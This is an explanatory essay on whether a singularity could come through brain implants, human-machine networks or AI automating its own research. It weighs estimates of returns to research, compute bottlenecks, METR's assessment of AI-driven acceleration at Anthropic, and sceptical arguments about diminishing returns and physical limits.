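The N1 implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. By early 2025, three people had used one for a combined total of over 4,900 hours. Zanichelli and colleagues report a top speed of 8.0 bits per second for controlling a cursor, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Neuralink's engineers reach about 10 bits per second with an ordinary mouse. Speech implants are also improving. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford decoded a paralysed woman's attempted speech at 62 words a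 minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute.

Brain implants are a great help to people who can't move or speak, but Bostrom doubts that they would do much for anyone else. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he notes that the eye already sends the brain about ten million bits per second. A screen can supply more information than anyone can absorb, without surgery. Making sense of the information is the slow part, and a faster connection wouldn't speed that up. Each brain also stores ideas in its own way, so one person's thoughts couldn't simply be loaded into another's brain.

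One reply is that Bostrom's figure covers only information going in. People send it out far more slowly, by speaking or typing, and an implant might read their intentions directly. But in a 2024 paper, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human thought and action proceed at only about ten bits per second, even in expert typists and video game players. If they are right, speaking and typing don't slow people down much.

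A stronger reply is that an implant could do some of the thinking itself, for example by serving as extra working memory. A little evidence suggests this could work. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded activity in the memory centres of people with epilepsy, then stimulated the same areas with patterns based on those recordings. The patients' short-term recall improved by about a third. If implants could also improve healthy people's memory, and kept improving it as the devices got better, Bostrom's comparison with a screen would not apply. Nobody has shown this yet, and the N1 has only 1,024 electrodes, or one for every 84 million neurons in the brain.

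Engineers without implants currently design brain implants, so the implants don't yet help produce better ones. That might change if implants made those engineers better at their work, but faster typing would help very little. For an engineer who spends a tenth of the day at the keyboard, instant typing would raise output by at most 11%, and the next model couldn't repeat the gain. An implant that improved thinking could have a larger effect, though each new version would still need surgery and probably years of medical trials.

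In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) expects that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up their biological core entirely. They might replace the brain part by part, in which case implants would eventually lead to something much like emulation.

### Networks of people and machines

Vinge thought that people and computers might become superhuman together before either did so alone. In 1993 he suggested letting teams of the two enter chess tournaments. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won such a tournament online, against teams that included grandmasters. They were unusually good at deciding which program to trust in which position. Better programs at first made these teams stronger, but the programs kept improving, and a human partner now adds little to the best of them.

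Networks can also combine many people's abilities. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers posted an unsolved problem on his blog, and 27 people worked out the main ideas of a proof in 37 days. A much larger group wouldn't have been proportionally faster. The number of possible pairs rises from 351 among 27 people to 3.6 million among 2,700, and nobody can read everything that so many colleagues write.

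Engineers use the internet to build better chips, software and networks, so it does help improve itself, but this feedback loop has been weak so far. The share of people online worldwide has risen from under 1% in 1993 to about three quarters, yet economic growth has not kept accelerating. In the United States, productivity grew faster for about a decade from the mid-1990s and then slowed again. There is also no sign that the internet has "woken up" as a single mind, although it is hard to say what would count as one.

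A network of people and machines could improve much faster if more of its members were machines, because machines can read more than people and engineers can copy them. But if the machines came to do most of the thinking, as they did in chess, this would become the AI route, with people still part of the network.

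## How far is AI research speeding itself up?

Many people expect AI to be the fastest route to a singularity because an AI company can run thousands of copies of a new model on the day its training finishes. Genetically enhanced children would need about 20 years to become researchers, and nobody can yet emulate a human brain. Another reason is that AI research happens mostly on computers, where researchers write code, run experiments and measure the results.

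The leading AI companies each employ thousands of researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, one company's computers could do the work of at least a few million top human researchers. The paper came out of a Cambridge University programme, and its more than 20 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity (Stan 2026, *The window for action may close*), but several work for companies that are trying to automate AI research.

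The number of AI systems doing research can grow even if the models don't get any smarter. Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year, so a company with a flat budget could run at least four times as many of these systems each year as the year before.

### Three loops

AI can feed back into its own development through software, through the design of chips and through their production.

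- Software: AI systems find better algorithms, training data and code, which produce better AI on the same chips. One round takes anything from seconds, for a change to the code around a model, to months, for a new model.
- Chip design: AI helps engineers design chips that do more calculations per dollar. One round usually takes a year or more, because engineers have to test each design and a factory has to make it.
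- Chip production: AI systems and robots build more chip factories and the machines that equip them. One round takes years. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there at the end of 2024.

Speeding up one step of a loop doesn't help much if the other steps stay slow. In 2021, Google researchers reported that a learning program could lay out the blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that took engineers months. Other researchers disputed the comparison, but even an instant layout wouldn't shorten the months of manufacturing that follow.

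So far, people have driven most of the growth in hardware, spending and algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year, better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three to six times as efficient. Together, these multiply "effective compute" by 11 to 22 a year. Effective compute is the computing power a company would have needed to get the same results without the better algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about half of the increase.

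Genewein and colleagues use a cautious figure of tenfold a year and note that the true rate may be higher. By their estimates, the fastest of the three loops acts on the largest source of growth.

### Estimating the returns to research

Even if AI did all the research, the software loop could produce runaway growth on a fixed stock of chips only if the returns to research (r) stayed above 1. Here, r is the number of times output doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

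To estimate r, researchers compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. They measure efficiency by the computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. For example, the computing power needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, has fallen by a factor of about three each year. Effort is harder to measure, so Eth and Davidson used the number of human researchers in a field as a stand-in. They looked at several areas of machine learning and computer science and found that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts r above 1.

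In a 2025 article for the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill gave central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress.

The uncertainty is much wider than those central estimates suggest. In a 2025 paper on how large a software explosion might be, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The table shows what different values of r would mean for an AI workforce on a fixed stock of chips, assuming the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, r stays constant and the AI researchers don't duplicate one another's work.

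| Returns to research (r) | Time for the tenth doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5,800 years | 9,000 years |
| 0.8 | 2.4 years | 12 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 2 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.9 | 9 days | 1.7 years |
| 3.6 | 2 days | 1.3 years |

An estimate of r = 1.2 is therefore weak evidence by itself that the loop would speed up. If the count of researchers was modestly wrong, the true value could be 0.8, and the loop would slow down. The estimates also come from a period when people did the research and many easy improvements remained. Even if r was 1.2 then, it could fall below 1 well before software became a thousand times as efficient.

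A value below 1 wouldn't rule out the AI route. Davidson, Houlden, Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek modelled software and hardware together in a 2026 paper and found, according to Chan and colleagues, that fast enough automation of research in both areas could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks resisted automation.

### Do experiments need ever more computing power?

Counting only researchers leaves out the computers they use. AI researchers test most ideas by training models, and their computing power has grown much faster than their numbers.

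A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each year a field's number of researchers doubles once, its computing power for experiments doubles twice, and the efficiency of its software doubles one and a half times. If the added researchers produced all of the efficiency gain, r is 1.5. Suppose instead that researchers and computing power contribute equally. The two inputs have doubled 1.5 times on average, so doubling both yields one doubling of efficiency, and doubling the researchers alone yields half a doubling. If computing power stayed fixed, the relevant value of r would be 0.5.

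This example assumes that more of one input can partly make up for a shortage of the other. Economists measure how easily one can replace the other by the elasticity of substitution. Suppose a laboratory gets a hundred times as much research labour and no more computing power, starting from a point at which the two matter equally. If the elasticity is 1, it produces ten times as much research. If the elasticity is 0.5, it produces less than twice as much, however many researchers it adds.

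Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). They collected data on the staff and computing power of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and got two incompatible answers:

- If what matters is the total computing power available for experiments, the elasticity is about 2.6. A hundred times as much labour would then produce about 35 times as much research in the example above.
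- If what matters is the number of experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, the elasticity is effectively zero, and extra labour would achieve almost nothing without more chips.

Researchers disagree because they count experiments differently. The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year, so a laboratory whose computing power quadruples in a year can run many more small experiments but no more at the largest scale. Chan and colleagues accept that, on the limited data available, a software explosion isn't possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

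They don't know whether experiments must grow in this way. Researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and a larger research workforce might get better at such predictions. Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments each year.

However, the benefits of some ideas become clear only at large scale. In *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues traced much of the efficiency gain since 2012 to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run, so a laboratory that could run only small experiments might have underrated it.

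Historical data can't settle whether more researchers can make up for limited computing power, because no laboratory has ever had a vast research workforce and few computers. A better test would be to give similar research teams different amounts of computing power.

### How much of the work does AI do?

People often treat three claims as one: that AI helps with AI research, that AI progress has become faster, and that each gain makes the next one larger. What has happened inside AI companies bears on all three, but the evidence is by far the strongest for the first.

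According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, OpenAI's systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. But GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can do.

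These shares don't translate directly into speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps people with the other 74%, or smaller, because they have to check its work.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, examined a report that Anthropic's engineers were producing about eight times as much code as before. If researchers used to spend half their time on coding, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, then even instant coding would let them finish only twice as many projects and write only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means they are using more code per project. Perhaps the extra code replaces other research work, for example by letting people test an idea instead of arguing about it. Or perhaps code has become so easy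 to produce that people write a lot of it for little benefit. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects the benefit to be modest. Many software companies have already handed nearly all their coding to AI and release new versions somewhat faster, but he sees no clear sign that their users are better off. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because AI can take over any task they can specify, leaving them the hard-to-specify work between tasks. In Anthropic's own data, the share of work at the highest level of automation was still zero.

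His comparison with ordinary software is useful but imperfect, because software companies have to find out what their customers want, while an AI researcher can often measure directly whether a change makes training cheaper. AI research may therefore be easier to automate than most work, as Chan and colleagues expect.

### Has progress become faster?

METR sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up AI research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on models, training runs and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or three times the earlier one.

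The main figure in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

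METR's staff were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the current acceleration. They guessed AI was responsible for about 80% of it, although other causes probably mattered more at the end of 2025. They also found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, but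 the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement, especially for the 80% figure.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public, writing in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

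The twofold estimate is for Anthropic alone, and the acceleration looks smaller across the industry. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might be too low, or that Anthropic tuned its models to benchmarks less than its competitors did.

Industry-wide figures can also mislead in the opposite direction. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's growth had sped up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

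The result also depends on which models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the released models alone fit a single jump in early 2026 and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks this explanation fails once the models Anthropic had not released are included. Its researchers use those models, so they are the right ones to count when measuring a feedback loop.

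Benchmark scores may not reflect useful work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam compared benchmark-based forecasts of the length of tasks that AI can complete with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks AI completes 80% of the time, Naam reports that the forecasts were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The gap at OpenAI also widened between June and October. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and a definite result, which real research often lacks. METR is also uncertain how well its figures reflect broader real-world ability.

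On this evidence, Anthropic's models are probably improving faster than they were two years ago, and AI is probably part of the reason. It is much less clear that the usefulness of AI as a whole is growing twice as fast.

### Does each gain make the next one larger?

A higher speed now is compatible with all three outcomes that Ord allows for: self-improvement might explode, raise the speed of progress by some fixed multiple, or soon fizzle out. METR's figure of 1.9 is an average over a year, so Anthropic's pace might have jumped to 1.9 times the old one in October 2025 and stayed there, or it might have climbed steadily from 1 to 2.8 times. If each pattern continued for another year, the constant pace would bring 1.9 years of progress at the old rate, and the climbing pace would bring 3.7.

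Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the climb could be very steep. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster research labour must have become:

1. Capability depends on both algorithms and the computing power used for training. If only the algorithms sped up, they must be improving about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
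2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure may be about ten.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, about 12, in informal reports of their own speed-up. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people judge poorly how much time their tools save, and Cotra's second step assumes an answer to the dispute over experiments. If extra labour could not replace any computing power, even a thousandfold speed-up in labour would not have doubled the pace.

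On Cotra's assumptions, doubling the pace of progress again would take roughly another fivefold increase in research labour, and more once researchers had used up the easier ideas. The central question is whether a model one generation better can provide that increase, and METR's published evidence isn't enough to answer it.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop in AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He thinks that progress has depended on exponentially growing resources, and that AI may have to keep improving just to maintain the current pace. Cotra agrees on the last point. The human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so the help from AI has to keep increasing for progress to stay twice as fast.

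His estimate implies that each gain helps produce a further gain between a tenth and a fifth as large, so the further gains would shrink quickly. Even at a fifth, the total would be 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25 times the original gain.

METR's figures suggest a stronger loop. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in pace, it adds about 0.8 units of progress to each unit that would have happened anyway. If the loop has reached a steady state, each gain must lead to a further gain about 44% as large, since 1 + 0.44 + 0.44² + … ≈ 1.8. That is more than twice Naam's upper figure, but less than half of the 100% needed for a loop to sustain itself. The calculation is crude, and it would understate the feedback if the loop were still getting stronger.

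Naam published his estimate in September, before METR's assessment, and said that he could be wrong and that better data was needed. The assessment makes his figure for the strength of the loop look low. It does less to weaken his claim that there was no sign of runaway acceleration, because progress can speed up once without running away.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in the other direction. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most. He cites METR's findings and AI's rapid progress in fields where computers can check the answers, such as mathematics. The analogy with mathematics is strongest for the parts of AI research where tests are quick and use few chips. A computer can check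 a proof in minutes, but finding out whether an idea improves the largest models may take months and many chips.

Forecasts of full automation vary. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that AI might lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. Both forecasts assume that recent trends will continue, but the rise from 1% to 26% covers only five months. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible at all.

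Even the people most worried about an explosion don't think the loop sustains itself yet. Chan and colleagues write that the productivity gains from automation have not reached the level needed for that, although they expect newer systems to be approaching it. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, an observed or expected doubling of the pace of progress that AI plausibly caused. Based on METR's report, she thinks the company has already crossed it.

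To show that each gain makes the next one larger, a company would need to measure several generations of models in the same way. For each generation, it would record how much the model sped up research, how much research the next improvement took, and how much computing power went to experiments. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the details of that finding.

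## What could stop self-improvement on every route?

METR's staff looked only one year ahead, at one company. Over a longer period, some obstacles could stop any system from improving itself, whether it consists of programs, brains or a whole economy. Thorstad combines most of them in one case against the singularity, and there is a serious reply to each.

### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond and never putting anything back. The fish in shallow water bite easily and are caught first. The rest are deeper and warier, so each catch takes longer than the last.

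The best-known measurements come from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They compared the growth a field achieved with the research effort behind it. Chip makers kept Moore's law going at a fairly steady pace between 1971 and 2014, but this took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

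Medicine shows an even steeper fall. Thorstad cites figures showing that in the 1950s American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s they approved less than one. Stricter rules for drug trials explain part of the fall, so a shortage of ideas isn't the only cause.

Thorstad grants that AI researchers would escape one cause of the decline in research productivity: people need ever more years to learn what others have already discovered. But he thinks the main cause is that the easier discoveries get made first, leaving harder ones, and this would slow AI researchers too.

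A loop can still accelerate if its research effort grows faster than the difficulty. Under Moore's law, chips doubled in capacity about every two years, so an 18-fold rise in the research needed per doubling over 43 years means that each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before. Companies supplied the extra effort by hiring people. If the chips did the research instead, and doubling their capacity doubled the number of researchers, twice as many researchers would have 14% more work to do, so the next doubling would take 57% as long. After 20 doublings, each new one would need about 15 times as much research as the first, but there would be about a million times as many researchers.

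Thorstad correctly warns that even a small decline in productivity becomes very large over many cycles. But the workforce also compounds, so the outcome depends on which compounds faster, and this differs greatly between fields. For the whole economy, the estimates by Bloom and colleagues imply that each doubling of technology takes roughly eight times as much research as the last, so a loop would have to multiply its researchers more than eightfold with each doubling to speed up. Drug discovery is hardly a loop, because a new blood pressure drug doesn't help researchers discover other drugs.

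The chip example is also too generous. New chip factories cost billions of dollars, and adding researchers doesn't pay for them. The 14% is an average from decades in which transistors had plenty of room to shrink, and the next few doublings may be much harder.

Feedback loops that would fade on their own can sometimes sustain each other. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative research effort produces only 0.6 of a doubling in the efficiency of AI software, and that the same is true of chips. Neither loop would accelerate alone, but the number of AI researchers depends on both software and chips, so doubling the effort in both produces 1.2 doublings of researchers, and growth speeds up.

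Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study a network of such links in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. They find that growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, automating all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. That date depends heavily on the trends continuing. The more robust result is that even steeply diminishing returns in one field don't by themselves determine whether growth across the network becomes explosive.

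### When one step won't speed up

Suppose a project takes ten hours, and a machine does nine hours of the work instantly. The project now takes one hour, so it is ten times as fast. It would still take an hour however much better the machine became at that work.

Thorstad uses a version of this example to argue that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. He describes it in terms of nine-tenths of the component processes, but the overall speedup depends on how much time they take, not how many there are. If one component in ten can't be sped up and takes half the total time, reducing the other nine to no time at all only doubles the speed, but if it takes 1% of the time, the speed rises a hundredfold.

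Every route has steps that look hard to speed up. Mines, power stations and factories take time to build, and children take time to grow up. Testing may be the most general bottleneck. Genewein and colleagues point out that researchers who think at superhuman speed would still have to wait for the results of their experiments. They also suggest that self-improvement could stall, or even go backwards, unless reliable feedback grows as fast as the system's abilities. Without feedback that shows which changes are improvements, a system has no way to choose among them. A geneticist who edits embryos has the same problem, as does a government that must wait decades for the results of school reforms.

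Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones gave the economic version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They model production as a large number of tasks that can't easily replace one another. As machines make some tasks cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on the rest. Farms employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employ less than 2% today. Farming has improved so much that further improvement now adds little to the economy. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". If machines take over a fixed share of the remaining tasks each year, the result can be steady exponential growth, even though automation never stops.

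The limit that the remaining tasks place on output also depends on the elasticity of substitution, here between tasks rather than between researchers and computing power. The table shows the largest possible gain when machines supply unlimited amounts of some work and the amount of other work stays the same. The percentages are shares of initial spending.

| Elasticity of substitution | Machines do 90% of the work | Machines do 99% of the work |
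|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.8 | 10,000 times | 100 million times |

If the elasticity is 1 or more, there is no upper limit. Economists can't measure the elasticity precisely even for today's economy, and it could change as machines take on new kinds of work. So the weak-link argument is compatible with both almost no gain and an enormous one.

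In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Christopher Tonetti fitted a weak-links model to the history of automation in the United States and then ran it forward. In the model, growth accelerates for the next 75 years, but very slowly. Output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. This projection is a good guide if AI spreads through the economy as earlier machines did, but a weaker one if AI takes over tasks much faster than they did.

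A bottleneck can also shrink. If machines go from doing 90% of the work to 99% and then 99.9%, the ceiling in the middle row of the table rises from ten to a hundred to a thousand. Fast enough automation can therefore overcome bottlenecks, as in the model by Davidson and colleagues. But this depends heavily on automation staying fast enough, and the last few tasks are probably the hardest to automate.

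Sometimes people can bypass a slow step instead of speeding it up. Finding the shape of a protein by experiment could take a biologist months or years. Programs such as AlphaFold can now predict many of these shapes in minutes. Biologists still need the slow experiments to check surprising predictions and to study what the programs handle badly, but they need them less often.

Thorstad concludes that one bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion, but his example supports a weaker claim, that a fixed bottleneck limits the speed of progress. Progress stops accelerating when it reaches that limit but continues at the higher speed it has reached.

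### How high is the ceiling?

Physics limits both computation and energy. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, known as Landauer's limit. Today's chips use thousands of times as much for each basic operation, so they can improve, but not indefinitely. Engineers might avoid part of this energy use with circuits that don't erase information. Signals also can't travel faster than light, which covers only about ten centimetres during one cycle of a three-gigahertz chip.

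People use about 20 trillion watts of power. If that grew by 2% a year, it would match all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in about 460 years, and the entire output of the Sun in about 1,500. Waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable well before the 460 years were up, unless most of the energy were used in space.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made a similar calculation for the economy in his 2021 essay *This Can't Go On*. At 2% growth a year, the world economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years. The galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. After 10,000 years, each atom would have to support about 10¹⁶ of them. Expanding beyond the galaxy wouldn't help, because nothing can cross even the galaxy in that time.

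One objection is that economic value isn't a quantity of matter, so people might come to value the same atoms more and more. Karnofsky reasonably finds it hard to imagine this reaching several world economies per atom. He concludes that the growth people now consider normal must be brief by historical standards, and that it will have to slow down or collapse, possibly after speeding up first. Physical limits therefore count against permanent steady growth just as much as against an explosion.

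We can infer little from them about the next century, because the nearest ceiling may still be very far above us. Ord distinguishes several ceilings. A perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn about the world, and could still fail to predict a chaotic system. The energy of one star would limit even the best possible software and hardware, and expansion to other stars would be slow. There may also be lower ceilings, because silicon chips may fall far short of the best possible hardware, and neural networks far short of the best possible software. A system might also lack the training data for some skills, or get stuck even earlier because of flaws in its original design. People or machines could get past some of these lower ceilings by switching to another kind of chip or program.

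A worked example shows why the height of the ceiling is so important. Suppose capability starts at 1, grows by about 10% a year at first, and follows this equation, in which K is the ceiling:

dA/dt = 0.1 × A² × (1 − A/K)

Without the last bracket, this is the growth equation with m = 2, which blows up in year 10.

| Ceiling (K) | Time to a hundredfold gain | Delay caused by the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
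| None | 9.9 years | None |
| 1 million | 9.9 years | 24 minutes |
| 1,000 | 9.9 years | 17 days |
| 150 | 10.3 years | 4½ months |
| 20 | Never | Permanent |

Every ceiling in the table rules out infinite growth, but only the lowest prevents the hundredfold gain. The same would be true of a population, an economy or a line of designed minds that followed this equation.

The ceiling differs from route to route. A living brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Its signals travel at no more than about 120 metres a second, while signals in optical fibre travel more than a million times as fast. Machines could therefore think much faster than brains, whatever the limits on the quality of their thinking.

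For AI, Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* estimates that better software could multiply effective compute by about ten trillion before reaching its limits, and that better chip technology could multiply it by a further million. The software figure is especially uncertain because nobody knows what the best possible learning algorithm looks like. But even if that figure had only half as many zeros, software alone could still multiply effective compute by about three million.

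Thorstad puts more weight on limits that are already close. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together produces more heat. He accepts that engineers may find ways around such limits, but expects growth to slow while they look. That is reasonable for hardware, but it applies less to software, which can improve without new chips.

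### Large inputs, small gains

A large increase in computing power would matter less if it produced only a small gain in ability. Thorstad's evidence about chess and Go comes from a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who also looked at protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of underground oil. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved by roughly equal steps. Thorstad also notes that the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase. Few people would call today's computers 33 million times as intelligent as those of 1972. If intelligence rises this slowly with its inputs, exponential growth in intelligence would require inputs that grow faster than exponentially.

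The evidence from games is weaker than it looks, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. Weather forecasting supports Thorstad's argument better. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting measurements grow. If these errors double every two days, forecasters have to halve them to see two days further ahead, and halve them again for each two days after that. A superintelligent forecaster would face the same difficulty. Some problems give small returns however one measures them, and they would still be hard after a singularity.

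But a self-improving system only has to be good at whatever improves it, and that probably doesn't include predicting next month's rain. Protein folding also shows that the relationship between computing power and performance can change. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored far higher than any earlier program in the field's main competition, and much of the gain came from a better design.

Small gains from each doubling of effective compute can also add up to a lot if enough doublings are possible. Forethought's two figures together allow about 63. If each doubling added only 50 Elo points in some skill, the total would be 3,150 points. In chess, only about 2,000 points separate a beginner from the world champion. At the tenfold annual growth that Genewein and colleagues use as a cautious estimate, 63 doublings would take 19 years without any acceleration. Tenfold growth may not last that long, since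 much of it comes from rising spending.

Inputs can be used to run more AI systems as well as to build better ones. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a fixed AI workload keeps falling fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They think millions or billions of human-level systems running at high speed could amount to superintelligence even if none of them surpassed a person. Thorstad's argument about intelligence doesn't rule this out, because it concerns how clever each system becomes.

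### Who has to prove what?

Besides citing these obstacles, Thorstad considers it extraordinary to claim that intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until machines are as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. He means that the claim starts with a low probability, so its defenders need several excellent reasons to expect such growth, beyond showing that it is possible. He grants that AI may approach human intelligence and objects only to the assumptions about growth.

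The demand for evidence is fair, but it doesn't settle how low the starting probability should be. Suppose someone finds evidence that is 20 times as likely if a singularity is coming as if one isn't. A person who started at 1% should move to about 17%, and a person who started at 10% to about 69%. Thorstad would start low because most rapid growth levels off. Others would start higher because economic growth has sped up before, and because Karnofsky's calculation shows that steady growth, the apparently modest alternative, can't continue forever.

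Thorstad rejects Chalmers's comparison with Turing and also disputes Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom calculates how fast a system's intelligence grows by dividing the effort put into improving it by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed to produce one more unit of intelligence. In one of his models, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, and intelligence goes to infinity after 18 months. Bostrom supported the assumption of falling recalcitrance with Moore's law, supposing that computing power had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort.

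Thorstad replies that research effort rose 18-fold rather than staying constant. He is right about the history, but correcting it changes the model little. The 18-fold rise is in the research needed for each doubling, and a doubling in 2014 added far more transistors than one in 1971, so the research needed per added transistor fell enormously. If research effort rose in proportion to chip capacity, Bostrom's assumption would give a growth exponent of 2, and the corrected figure would give about 1.8, still well above 1. Thorstad's other objection is stronger, because more transistors don't bring proportionately more intelligence.

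Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson answered Thorstad and other sceptics in *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025). In the philosophical half of their answer, they distinguish a strong hypothesis, which requires very ambitious growth, from a weak one, on which AI progress becomes rapid once AI systems can contribute to AI research. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for anyone concerned with AI safety. In the other half, they present evidence that machine learning has improved fast enough to make even the strong version plausible, and a mathematical model of when it would hold.

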